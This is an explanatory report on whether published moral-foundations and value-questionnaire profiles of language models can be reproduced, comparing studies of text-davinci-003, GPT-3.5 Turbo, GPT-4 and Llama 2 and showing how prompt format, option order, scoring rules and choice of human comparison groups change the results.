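# Reproducibility of Published Value Profiles of Language Models

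## What a language model's value profile is and what reproducing one means

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. For several years, researchers have been giving these models questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, and publishing the scores as the models' values or moral foundations. A model's value profile is its set of scores on the scales of one questionnaire. Papers on what seems to be the same model often report different profiles, and readers can't easily tell whether the model changed, the researchers asked the questions differently, or the answers vary even when the same questions are repeated.

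"Values" is shorthand here for systematic patterns in a model's answers. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use such words this way in *Large language model psychometrics* and make no claim about an inner state behind the patterns. They also distinguish a psychological test's reliability, meaning that its results stay consistent, from its validity, meaning that it measures what its makers intended. Reproducibility is a matter of reliability, so a profile could be reproduced many times and still be a poor guide to how the model behaves outside questionnaires.

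### The questionnaires

Many of the published profiles rest on moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. According to the theory, people everywhere share a handful of intuitive moral concerns but give them different weight. The original version has five:

- care, the aversion to seeing others suffer;
- fairness, the concern with justice, rights and cheating;
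- loyalty to one's family, group or country;
- authority, the respect for hierarchy and tradition;
- purity, the wish to keep body and soul free of what is disgusting or degrading.

Some papers write "harm" for care, "ingroup" for loyalty and "sanctity" for purity. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023; WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) recounts that American liberals tend to score somewhat higher than conservatives on care and fairness, and conservatives score higher on the other three. This pattern lets researchers turn the five scores into a political label.

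The usual instrument is the 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire, or MFQ-30 (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008). In the first half, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One care item is "Whether or not someone was cruel". In the second half, they rate their agreement with statements, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One purity item is "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue". Each half has three items per foundation. Two unscored items, one about whether someone was good at math and one about whether it is better to do good than to do bad, bring the printed total to 32. They help detect inattentive respondents, since someone who rates math ability as highly relevant to right and wrong is probably not reading the items.

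Each foundation's score is the mean of its six items, so it runs from 0 to 5, and changing one answer by one label changes the score by a sixth of a point. On the 2008 form, people add up the six answers instead, which gives a scale from 0 to 30. The form lists averages for politically moderate Americans of 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity, or about 3.4, 3.4, 2.7, 2.8 and 2.1 after division by six. *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition*, a study of human respondents, used software that coded the same answers from 1 to 6, which raises every score by exactly one point. Anyone comparing a model's profile with human averages has to check which coding produced those averages.

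Some studies of language models use only the relevance half, which is risky. *Measuring Morality* (Wormley, Scott and colleagues, 2023) analysed answers from 464,229 people and found that a statistical model fits them much better when it treats relevance items and judgment items as two different kinds. A score from the 15 relevance items is therefore noisier than the score from all 30 and also measures something partly different.

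Atari and colleagues also criticized the MFQ-30 because items on the same scale often correlate less than psychologists would like, and because populations use the answer labels differently, so their raw scores may not be comparable. Their replacement, the MFQ-2, has 36 items in a single format: respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them. It splits fairness into equality (everyone gets the same) and proportionality (people get what they earn), so an MFQ-2 profile has six scores and no single fairness score to compare with the MFQ-30's.

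The Moral Foundations Vignettes use 132 one-sentence scenes instead of abstract principles. In each scene, the reader witnesses somebody doing something, such as cheating or insulting a stranger, and rates how wrong it is on a five-point scale. Some scenes, included as controls, break only a social convention.

The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) is based on a different theory, developed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It distinguishes ten basic values, including power, hedonism, tradition and benevolence, and arranges them in a circle where neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. Respondents read a short description of a person ("It is important to her to have a good time") and rate how much that person is like them. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares versions with 21, 40 and 57 items. The 57-item version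 can also divide the circle into 19 narrower values, so two PVQ profiles may have different numbers of scores.

### From an item to a score

A person can answer a questionnaire item by ticking a box, but with a model the researcher has to turn the item into text and the model's reply into a number. Two published procedures illustrate the steps. Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave the MFQ-30 to several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the MFQ-2 in eight languages to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and MistralNeMo. Two studies can differ at every step below.

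1. The researcher writes a prompt template, the fixed text around each item. Abdulhai and colleagues listed the six labels in words and added one solved example, the sentence "The sky is blue" with an arbitrary label attached. They rotated that label through all six options so that none got an advantage. Aksoy put the labels in a system prompt (instructions that precede the user's text) and added six rules, including a ban on words such as "cannot" and "unfortunately". Other researchers may use digits for labels, or reverse their order.

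2. The researcher inserts the item. Abdulhai and colleagues sent every item separately, with the instructions repeated, so that earlier answers could not colour later ones. A person filling in the form sees all the items in a row, and a researcher can imitate this by pasting the whole questionnaire into one conversation. The language of the item is a further choice.

3. The model generates an answer. For each possible next token (a word or part of a word) it computes a probability given the text so far, which Ye and colleagues write as P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) = f(x₍<ₜ₎; θ), where xₜ is the next token, x₍<ₜ₎ the text before it and θ the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The software then takes the most probable token or draws one at random, and the temperature setting controls how random the draw is. Abdulhai and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and put each item 50 times. Since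 temperature 0 leaves little to chance, most of the variation among the 50 answers presumably came from the changing example label. Aksoy ran each questionnaire 100 times per language and model.

4. A program parses the answer, that is, finds the rating in it. "Very relevant" becomes a 4. An answer that hedges between two labels becomes whatever the parsing rule makes of it.

5. The researcher decides what to do with answers that contain no rating. Abdulhai and colleagues left out GPT-3's Ada engine entirely because its replies were so hard to parse. Aksoy's rules aim to prevent such replies, but one of them also forbids negative sentences about the subject of the item, and this may nudge the ratings upward. The treatment of gaps matters too. Suppose a model rates five purity items at 4 and returns a refusal on chastity. Its purity score is 4.0 if the researcher drops the refusal and 3.3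 if the refusal counts as 0.

6. The researcher reduces many answers per item to one. If 26 of 50 runs give a 3 and 24 give a 5, the majority answer is 3 and the mean is 3.96. Should all six items of a foundation split this way, the same raw answers yield scores almost a whole point apart. Abdulhai and colleagues preferred the majority vote because a mean can be a number that no human respondent could have ticked. Their appendix, however, also describes averaging over six responses, one for each example label, so anyone repeating the study needs the published code to settle which rule produced the scores.

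7. The researcher averages the items of each foundation and, usually, interprets the result by comparing it with human groups.

Human studies use the check items to exclude careless respondents. Abdulhai and colleagues reprint both items but do not describe using them to screen the models.

### Which model gave the answers

The model behind a product name such as "GPT-4" can change. A snapshot is a dated, fixed version, such as gpt-4-0613. An alias is an undated name, such as "gpt-4", which the provider can point to a newer snapshot at any time. A study that used an alias and does not report a date may have measured any of several models.

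A model's name does not always show whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or is an alias that can move to a newer one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, guarantees that models with the same snapshot date are identical on all platforms and do not change. Its "-latest" names are aliases that move to the newest snapshot, and the undated name claude-sonnet-4-5 is also an alias. But from the 4.6 generation on, each release has an undated name that refers to a fixed snapshot, so claude-sonnet-4-6 always refers to the same weights.

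The serving layer sits between the user and the weights and consists of filters, hidden instructions, hardware and the software that runs the model. A provider can leave a snapshot's weights unchanged but alter a filter that decides which answers reach the researcher. A silent update is any change to the model or the serving layer made without changing the model's name.

Researchers can avoid much of this with open-weight models such as Llama 2, whose weights anyone can download. Aksoy ran Llama 3.1 and MistralNeMo on local machines, which gave the researcher control of the serving layer, but reached the two GPT models through OpenAI's API, which lets programs send requests to the company's servers. Providers also shut down API-only models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists removals, and a user's table in *Deprecation notice*, a post on the company's developer forum, dates the shutdown of gpt-3.5-turbo-0301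 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 to 13 September 2024. Some models were never open to outsiders. Abdulhai and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google, tested a version of PaLM that had no public API at the time.

### Rerun, recomputation and replication

Someone who doubts a published profile can check it in three ways. In a rerun, they send the same prompts to the same model with the same settings and see whether they get the same scores. In a recomputation, they recalculate the scores from the stored answers with the original code. In a replication, they design their own study of the same model, collect new answers and compare the results.

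The established terms do not match these exactly. In the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), "reproducibility" means recomputation, and "replicability" covers any study that gathers its own data, which would include a rerun. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, defines the terms differently. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is "reproduced" when a different team obtains it with the original team's materials, and "replicated" when the different team builds its materials independently. ACM would therefore call a rerun by outsiders a reproduction. Until that year ACM had used the two words the other way round, so a claim that a profile "was reproduced" is unclear without a definition.

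The checks call for different standards. The National Academies expect a recomputation to match almost to the last digit, and a failure probably comes from an error or an undocumented choice in the analysis. A failed rerun points to random sampling or a change in the model or serving layer. A failed replication is the hardest to interpret because it could come from any of the seven steps. Recomputation is the only check still possible after a model is shut down, provided the researchers kept the raw answers.

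### Level, order and verdict

According to the National Academies, the success of a replication is often a matter of degree. For value profiles, it also depends on what the two studies are supposed to agree on. They agree in level if each foundation gets about the same score in both, in order if they rank the foundations the same way, and in verdict if they support the same conclusion. One such conclusion is the nearest-group label, which identifies the human group whose average profile is closest to the model's.

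The numbers below are invented, including those for the two human groups. The last two columns give the distance to each group, which is the sum of the absolute differences on the five foundations, as Abdulhai and colleagues calculate it.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Distance to liberals | Distance to conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
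| Study B | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Study C | 3.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Liberals | 3.7 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 | | |
| Conservatives | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | | |

Studies A and B rank the values in the same order, but every score is one point higher in A, so the model is labeled "conservative" in A and "liberal" in B. A mix-up between 0–5 and 1–6 coding would produce this difference. Scores in B and C never differ by more than 0.2, and both studies call the model "liberal", but they rank care and fairness in opposite orders, and likewise loyalty and authority.

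The right choice among the three criteria depends on the purpose. Schwartz notes that researchers can work out priorities from ratings of each value's absolute importance, and that priorities are usually what relates to behaviour. This supports comparing the order of values, and many studies with his questionnaires subtract each respondent's own average before making comparisons. But agreement in order can be easy to get. Moderate Americans also rank care and fairness highest, so two studies that both report this ranking do not reveal much about a particular model.

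Verdicts, such as which human group a model most resembles, are the most quotable results and can be the most fragile. Abdulhai and colleagues compared their models with nine human groups: liberals, moderates and conservatives from an anonymous online sample, the United States and South Korea. PaLM was closest to Korean conservatives, at a distance of 0.900, followed by Korean moderates at 0.933. Changing the answer to a single item by one label shifts a foundation's score by 0.167, five times the 0.033 gap between those two groups, and can be enough to change which group is closest.

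## Two studies of text-davinci-003

In 2023, two teams published moral foundations results for text-davinci-003, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The name contains a version number, so both teams probably tested the same weights, and most of the difference between their results should come from their methods. Abdulhai and colleagues call the model DaVinci3. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) call it GPT-3.5 in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*. Later papers mostly use "GPT-3.5" for the chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo, although a few also use it for text-davinci-003.

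### Two ways of asking

Park and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could stand in for human participants in psychology experiments. They used 14 of the 28 published studies that psychologists had repeated with large samples in the Many Labs 2 project, choosing ones they could give the model as plain text. In one study, people first place themselves on a seven-point scale from "strongly liberal" to "strongly conservative", then rate 15 relevance items like those in the first half of the MFQ-30. The study includes the political question because the original experiment compared liberals with conservatives.

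Park and colleagues gave the model the whole survey in one prompt. Their sample prompt instructs the model to replace each "[blank]" with a single capital letter and repeats this in a checklist after the questions. Each rating therefore came after the model's answer about politics and all its earlier ratings. The human experiment shuffled the 15 items for each participant, but Park and colleagues kept one fixed order because 15 items have about 1.3 trillion possible orders.

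| | Abdulhai and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items | all 30 | 15 relevance items |
| Presentation | one item per prompt | whole survey in one prompt |
| Before the item | instructions, one solved example with a rotating label | instructions, political question, earlier items |
| Highest relevance label | "extremely relevant" | "always relevant" |
| Temperature | 0 | 1.0 |
| Runs | 50 per item (appendix: 6) | 1,030 surveys |
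| Summary of the runs | majority vote | mean |
| Human groups for comparison | 9 | 4 |

The two procedures differ in every row, so nobody can trace a difference in the results to a single difference in procedure. Park and colleagues came close to testing one of these on its own. In their first round, they left out the opening political question by mistake, noticed this only after analysing the answers, and ran the survey again. Comparing the two rounds would show how much that question alters the 15 ratings.

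### The "correct answer" effect

The planned comparison of liberals and conservatives failed because the model never identified itself as liberal. It answered "strongly conservative" in 1,026 of the 1,030 runs (99.6%) and "moderate" in the other four. Of the original human participants, 59% were liberal, 24% moderate and 17% conservative.

Park and colleagues named this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answers a question of opinion about as uniformly as people answer 2 + 2. They count the effect as present when at least 99% of runs give the same answer to a question central to the study, a threshold they call arbitrary. Six of the 14 studies met it. In all 1,040 runs of another survey, the model preferred a kiss from a favourite film star to $50, whether the prize was offered with certainty or with a 1% chance. In all 1,030 runs of a third, it judged it impermissible to push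 a man in front of a trolley to save five others. Park and colleagues then told the model to answer the trolley question as a person of a randomly chosen age, gender, religion, ethnicity and education, and it still gave the same answer in all 982 usable runs.

They had not expected this at temperature 1.0, then OpenAI's default. If zᵢ is the score that the model computes for token i, and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

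pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T).

As T approaches 0, the top-scoring token takes all the probability, and as T grows, all tokens approach equal probability. At T = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged, so the share of runs that give a particular answer to the first question estimates the probability the model assigns to that answer. The 99.6% means that the answers were sampled at random, but the model assigned nearly all the probability to one of them.

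To test whether the model's uniform answers to the political question reflected a firm trait, Park and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options and ran the survey another 1,030 times. The model answered "strongly liberal" in 1,023 runs (99.3%) and "moderate" in seven. In both orders, it nearly always chose the last option.

They reversed the options for all nine "correct answers" they had found and counted an answer as robust if at least 90% of runs still gave it. Six passed. Besides the political question, two failed:

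- Asked how much praise a company chairman deserves for a helpful side effect, 99.2% of runs first answered "a lot of praise", and after the reversal 96.3% answered "no praise". Both were the last of seven options.
- With a 1% chance of each prize, the preference for the kiss fell from 100% to 54%.

Position does not explain everything, because when the side effect was harmful, 94% of runs still assigned the maximum blame after the reversal. Park and colleagues suggest that the model favours the last option in a long list and the first when there are only two. They leave open whether the uniformity comes from the training data, from later fine-tuning or from something OpenAI did to inputs and outputs.

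A result can hold across many runs and still fail to replicate when the prompt changes. Rerunning the same prompt would almost certainly have found the model conservative again, but a replication with the options reversed would have found it liberal. On this question, 1,030 runs with the options in one order provide little more evidence than a single run, because they all test the same prompt.

Abdulhai and colleagues found something similar but didn't name it. Their appendix lists the standard deviations of the answers to the first ten questions. For text-davinci-003, five of the ten are exactly zero, while none are for its predecessor, text-davinci-002. Answers to the other five sometimes vary widely. If the list follows the printed numbering, "Whether or not someone acted unfairly" has a standard deviation of 1.12 on the scale from 0 to 5. The most likely cause is the rotating example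 label. Abdulhai and colleagues also tested whether profiles stay stable after a random book dialogue, but they show those results only for text-davinci-002 and PaLM. Their finding that moral foundations are relatively consistent across contexts therefore doesn't cover text-davinci-003.

### Opposite self-descriptions, similar scores

The reversal gave Park and colleagues two sets of runs that differ completely in stated politics. The table shows the average relevance ratings for each set, along with the human groups' ratings from a 2011 study by Graham and others. This report adds the last column, which is the mean of the five scores.

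| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, "conservative" runs | 3.84 | 4.26 | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.07 | 3.35 |
| Model, "liberal" runs | 4.02 | 4.33 | 2.10 | 3.36 | 2.88 | 3.34 |
| Human liberals | 3.93 | 4.04 | 2.06 | 1.88 | 1.44 | 2.67 |
| Human moderates | 3.68 | 3.77 | 2.56 | 2.37 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Human conservatives | 3.48 | 3.44 | 3.03 | 2.81 | 2.88 | 3.13 |
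| Human libertarians | 3.26 | 3.66 | 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.31 | 2.42 |

Human liberals and conservatives differ by a total of 4.39 points across the five foundations, while the model's "liberal" and "conservative" runs differ by 0.60. On authority, the human groups differ by 0.93 points, and the model's runs differ by 0.02 in the opposite direction.

The remaining shifts are real but much smaller than one would expect from the political label. The "liberal" runs score higher on care and fairness and lower on loyalty and purity, as human liberals do. With about 1,000 runs on each side, chance is a poor explanation for the 0.18 difference in care. Park and colleagues call this pattern post hoc rationalisation, since the model predicts text that fits what came before, which in these runs included "strongly liberal".

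The two sets of runs reproduce each other well in level and order. Their scores never differ by more than 0.19, and both rank the foundations in the order fairness, care, authority, purity, loyalty. However, Park and colleagues reversed only the options of the political question, not the relevance labels, so the agreement does not show that the foundation scores would stay similar if those labels were reversed.

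### Calculating the nearest group

Park and colleagues conclude that the model has "right-leaning" moral foundations even when it describes itself as liberal. To get there, they compared the model's five scores mᵢ with each group's averages hᵢ using three measures:

- summed absolute difference, Σ|mᵢ − hᵢ|, the one Abdulhai and colleagues use;
- Euclidean distance, √Σ(mᵢ − hᵢ)², in which one large gap counts for more than several small ones;
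- cosine similarity, Σmᵢhᵢ / (√Σmᵢ² · √Σhᵢ²), which compares the proportions among the scores and ignores their overall height. Here a higher number means a closer match.

For the "liberal" runs, the absolute gaps are as follows.

| Gap to | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 1.48 | 1.44 | 3.34 |
| Moderates | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 3.14 |
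| Conservatives | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 2.91 |

Park and colleagues, who worked with unrounded means, give the sums as 3.339, 3.147 and 2.920, with conservatives nearest. Euclidean distance, which squares the gaps before adding them, puts moderates slightly nearer: the published distances are 1.499 for moderates and 1.505 for conservatives. Cosine similarity also favours moderates, at 0.9882 against 0.9830, so the model's label depends on which measure is applied to the same five numbers.

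A small change in the ratings would also reverse the result by summed difference. Each foundation has three items, so moving one item by one label changes the foundation's score by a third of a point. If every "liberal" run had rated a single purity item one label lower, the distance to conservatives would have risen to about 3.25 and the distance to moderates fallen to about 2.81.

The rightward lean comes from authority and purity. On care, fairness and loyalty combined, the "liberal" runs differ from human liberals by only 0.42 and from conservatives by 2.36. On authority, the model scores half a point above the human conservatives.

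Part of the lean may reflect high ratings. The model's mean rating across the five foundations is higher than that of any human group, and conservatives have the highest mean among the humans. A respondent who rates nearly everything as relevant tends to come out close to conservatives on any measure that adds up raw differences. Subtracting each profile's own mean first, as many studies with Schwartz's questionnaires do, removes this effect. The "liberal" runs are then nearest to moderates, at a distance of 2.02, compared with 2.70 for conservatives. The "conservative" runs are about equally far from both, at 2.14 and 2.09. Park and colleagues also warn that the lean may come from their prompt, in which the model only had to indicate whether it cared about each value.

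By summed difference, the model's "liberal" runs are farther from even the nearest human group than human moderates are from human conservatives (2.23).

### The choice of human groups

Abdulhai and colleagues drew nine human groups from three samples: 1,613 anonymous volunteers from the research website Project Implicit, 7,226 American college students and 478 South Korean college students. Text-davinci-003 was closest to moderate Koreans. The table compares their result for each sample with those of Park and colleagues.

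| Model scores | Human sample | Measure | Nearest | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulhai and colleagues | anonymous | summed difference | conservatives, 2.770 | moderates, 3.417 |
| | American students | summed difference | moderates, 2.616 | conservatives, 2.900 |
| | Korean students | summed difference | moderates, 1.817 | liberals, 1.833 |
| Park and colleagues, "liberal" runs | 2011 study | summed difference | conservatives, 2.920 | moderates, 3.147 |
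| | | Euclidean distance | moderates, 1.499 | conservatives, 1.505 |
| | | cosine similarity | moderates, 0.9882 | conservatives, 0.9830 |
| Park and colleagues, "conservative" runs | 2011 study | summed difference | conservatives, 2.704 | moderates, 2.934 |
| | | Euclidean distance | conservatives, 1.324 | moderates, 1.513 |
| | | cosine similarity | conservatives, 0.9874 | moderates, 0.9873 |

Abdulhai and colleagues would have called the model conservative if they had used only the anonymous sample, and moderate if they had used only the American students. Among the Koreans, moderates lead liberals by 0.016, about a tenth of the difference that one label on one of the 30 items can make.

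The anonymous sample seems to come from the same 2009 experiment that Park and colleagues repeated, and they report that its participants rated 15 relevance items. If so, the distance of 2.770 is between a model's scores on 30 items and human scores on 15, and part of it may reflect the different items rather than different values.

A broader claim by Abdulhai and colleagues also depends on the choice of sample. They write that text-davinci-003 is further from human populations than text-davinci-002 and suggest that training on human feedback may be why. In their table, text-davinci-003 is further from three of the nine groups, equally far from one and closer to five, including all three Korean groups. The claim holds for the distance to the nearest group, which is 1.230 for text-davinci-002 and 1.817 for text-davinci-003.

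### A label that travelled

The two papers appear to agree on the label. In the journal version, published under the same title, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) present their right-leaning result as consistent with earlier work. They say that Abdulhai and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, including text-davinci-003, and found that all four were closest to conservatives.

The paper they cite is a 2023 workshop version, in which Abdulhai and colleagues tested three engines, listed only as DaVinci, Curie and Babbage, and found all three nearest to a conservative group. But the nine distances for "DaVinci" are identical to those for text-davinci-002 in the fuller paper of October 2023, and the workshop version has no row for text-davinci-003. The conservative label therefore almost certainly belongs to text-davinci-002. The 2024 conference version has the same abstract as the October 2023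 paper, and it names no nearest group for any model. Whether a citation supports the label therefore depends on which version of the paper, and which row, it refers to.

### Where the two studies agree

Both teams found that text-davinci-003's stated or assigned politics hardly affect its moral foundations. Abdulhai and colleagues put sentences such as "You are politically liberal" before the questionnaire. This worked to some extent with text-davinci-002, whose distance from anonymous liberals fell from 4.033 to 2.533, but text-davinci-003 did not show the same ability to move towards the matching human group. Park and colleagues had the model supply its own political label and saw shifts of at most 0.19 on any foundation. This shared result is the best-supported finding of the two studies because their procedures have so little in common.

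The two studies also agree that, among liberals, moderates and conservatives, liberals are the furthest from the model. This holds in both of the non-Korean samples that Abdulhai and colleagues used, and on all three of Park and colleagues' measures. In the Korean sample, conservatives are the furthest. The data from both studies support describing the model as further from American liberals than from American moderates or conservatives, though this description is less quotable than "conservative".

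It is unclear whether the two studies agree on the profile itself, because Abdulhai and colleagues report distances for text-davinci-003 and not its five scores, and many different profiles can produce the same total distance. Park and colleagues have put their survey answers and analysis files in a public repository, and Abdulhai and colleagues have published their code. If Abdulhai and colleagues' raw answers still exist, someone could score the 15 relevance items from both studies by the same rule. This would remove two of the differences between the studies without running the model again.

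## Studies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compared

After text-davinci-003, researchers mostly tested OpenAI's chat models GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and Llama 2, which Meta released in several sizes. Five studies from 2023 and 2024 put moral foundations questions to these models for different reasons. *DENEVIL* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for provoking models into writing text that violates moral principles, and uses the MFQ-30 as a conventional test alongside it. *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models* (Tlaie, 2024) combines the questionnaire with ethical dilemmas. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models that endorse a value in the abstract also apply it to concrete scenes. *MoralBench* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns the questionnaire into a benchmark on which models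 earn points. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeats eight experiments on human judgment, one of which used the relevance half of the MFQ-30.

All five papers name the OpenAI snapshots, so it is possible to see which results concern the same model.

| Study | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Items | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
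| Duan and colleagues | gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | gpt-4-0613, without questionnaire scores | 13B-chat, 70B, 70B-chat | all 30 | 1 for OpenAI models, 0.9 for open ones |
| Tlaie | gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 7B | original questionnaire, number of items unstated | unstated |
| Nunes and colleagues | none | gpt-4-0613 | 70B-chat, dropped | all 30 and both check items | 1.2 for GPT-4, 0.95 for Llama 2 |
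| Ji and colleagues | gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | gpt-4-0613 | 70B, base or chat unstated | MFQ-30 items in a new format | 0.7 |
| Almeida and colleagues | none | gpt-4-0314 | 70B-chat | relevance half, no check items | 1.2 for GPT-4, 0.85 for Llama 2 |

"7B" means the model has seven billion weights. A base model has only learned to continue text, while developers have trained a "chat" version further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

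The prompt templates have little in common. Duan and colleagues turned each item into a separate question, listed six numbered labels and ended each prompt with the word "Answer". Nunes and colleagues sent 16 shuffled items at a time, with a system prompt that required only numbers and forbade explanations. Ji and colleagues allowed only "Agree" or "Disagree". Tlaie describes the prompt only as "canonical" and refers readers to a public repository for the raw inputs and outputs.

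Even the temperature settings are hard to compare. Almeida and colleagues set GPT-4's temperature to 1.2 because its answers hardly varied at the default of 1. They note that OpenAI's scale runs from 0 to 2, while the scales for the other models they tested run from 0 to 1, and that the same setting does not seem to have the same effect in different models.

The next table leaves out the study by Almeida and colleagues. Their main finding, which covers all eight experiments together, is that GPT-4's answers resemble human answers most, by a clear margin.

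| Study | Runs | Usable runs | Five scores | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | 10 answers per item | unstated | in percent, none for GPT-4 | OpenAI models score low on authority |
| Tlaie | 20 questionnaires per model | unstated | only in a figure | all models strongly liberal except Llama 2 |
| Nunes and colleagues | 200 conversations per model | 91% or 94.5% for GPT-4 | missing | GPT-4 is consistent within each questionnaire, "hypocritical" between them |
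| Ji and colleagues | 5 | unstated | points for agreeing with people | Llama 2 and GPT-4 are the most advanced |

The two percentages for Nunes and colleagues come from a small discrepancy in their run counts. They discarded 11 of GPT-4's 200 runs because the number of answers was wrong, and another seven because the model disagreed that it is better to do good than to do bad. That leaves 182, but their table of valid runs shows 189, apparently a count from before the second step. The valid-answer rate matters because it can be close to zero. Google's Gemini Pro produced three usable runs out of 200, and Nunes and colleagues dropped the model.

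### Converting the percentages

Only Duan and colleagues print five scores for any of these models, and they give them as percentages without a formula. They describe adding up the answers within each foundation, which gives a total T of at most 30. If the percentage is P = 100 × T/30, the score on the usual scale is T/6 = P/20. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo's 81.11% for care would correspond to a total of 24.33 and a score of 4.06.

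Their human scores confirm the formula. The 67.33% for care corresponds to a total of 20.2, the average for politically moderate Americans on the 2008 form, and the other four percentages match that group's averages just as exactly. "Human" in their table therefore refers to American moderates.

The last two columns below show the two nearest of the four human groups that Park and colleagues used, measured by summed absolute difference. These columns are not in the original.

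| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Nearest | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 3.78 | 2.61 | 2.78 | 1.50 | 2.67 | conservatives, 2.90 | moderates, 2.92 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 4.06 | 3.28 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.44 | conservatives, 1.52 | moderates, 3.29 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 4.11 | 3.00 | 2.89 | 2.72 | 3.67 | conservatives, 2.09 | moderates, 3.46 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 2.89 | 3.39 | 2.44 | 2.61 | 2.67 | conservatives, 1.64 | moderates, 2.11 |
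| Llama-2-70B (base) | 1.61 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.00 | libertarians, 8.10 | liberals, 9.35 |
| American moderates | 3.37 | 3.42 | 2.67 | 2.75 | 2.10 | | |

The percentages also cast doubt on the stated number of runs. Duan and colleagues write that they averaged ten responses per item, which would usually produce fractional totals. But every percentage for a model is, apart from rounding, a multiple of 1/90, which is what averaging three whole-number totals out of 30 would produce. The standard deviations fit this too. For example, 1.57, which appears five times, is the standard deviation of three totals when two are equal and the third differs by one point. Duan and colleagues may have rounded each item's average and repeated the procedure three times, but their description of the test mentions neither step.

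They comment on the results only once, saying that text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo score lower on authority, perhaps because OpenAI deliberately limited "power-seeking". GPT-3.5 Turbo's authority score is lower only in comparison with its own other scores, and even then it ties with loyalty. At 3.00, it is the highest authority score of any model they list, and higher than that of American moderates.

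The scores also fit poorly with a common summary of the field. According to Ye and colleagues, studies converge on a harm-avoidant moral profile that often prioritizes fairness. Three of the four instruction-tuned models in the table score highest on care, but they score lower on fairness than on purity.

### A third result for text-davinci-003

The text-davinci-003 row in Duan and colleagues' table is directly comparable with Park and colleagues' scores, and the two profiles contradict each other. Park and colleagues found an authority score of about 3.35, higher than that of human conservatives, while Duan and colleagues found 1.50, lower than that of human liberals. On fairness, Park and colleagues found about 4.3 and Duan and colleagues about 2.6. Across all five foundations, the profiles are 4.5 to 4.7 points apart, depending on which of Park and colleagues' two sets of runs one uses,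 which is more than the distance between human liberals and conservatives.

Park and colleagues used only the 15 relevance items, but this cannot explain the whole gap. Their three authority items add up to about 10 points. In Duan and colleagues' study, all six authority items add up to 9 points, with a standard deviation of zero. Even if the model had rated the three judgment items at 0, its relevance ratings would have been lower than in Park and colleagues' survey.

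Sampling is unlikely to explain the difference either, because each of Park and colleagues' averages rests on about 1,000 runs, and the standard deviations for this model in Duan and colleagues' table are at most 0.16 points. The remaining explanations are the prompt template and the serving layer. Duan and colleagues asked one reworded item at a time, while Park and colleagues gave the model a whole survey that opened with a political question. Duan and colleagues also accessed the model through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, with content moderation switched off. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown, but together they can move a foundation score by almost two points even when the model version stays the same.

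The summed difference still makes conservatives the nearest group in both studies, though by only 0.02 in Duan and colleagues' data. Two studies can therefore identify the same nearest group even when their scores differ greatly.

### What MoralBench measures

Ji and colleagues report a number for each foundation, which makes their results look like a profile. In the first of their two tests, the model answers "Agree" or "Disagree" to a statement for which earlier research supplies an average human rating H between 0 and 5. The model's score L for the statement is

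- L = H if it answers "Agree",
- L = 5 − H otherwise.

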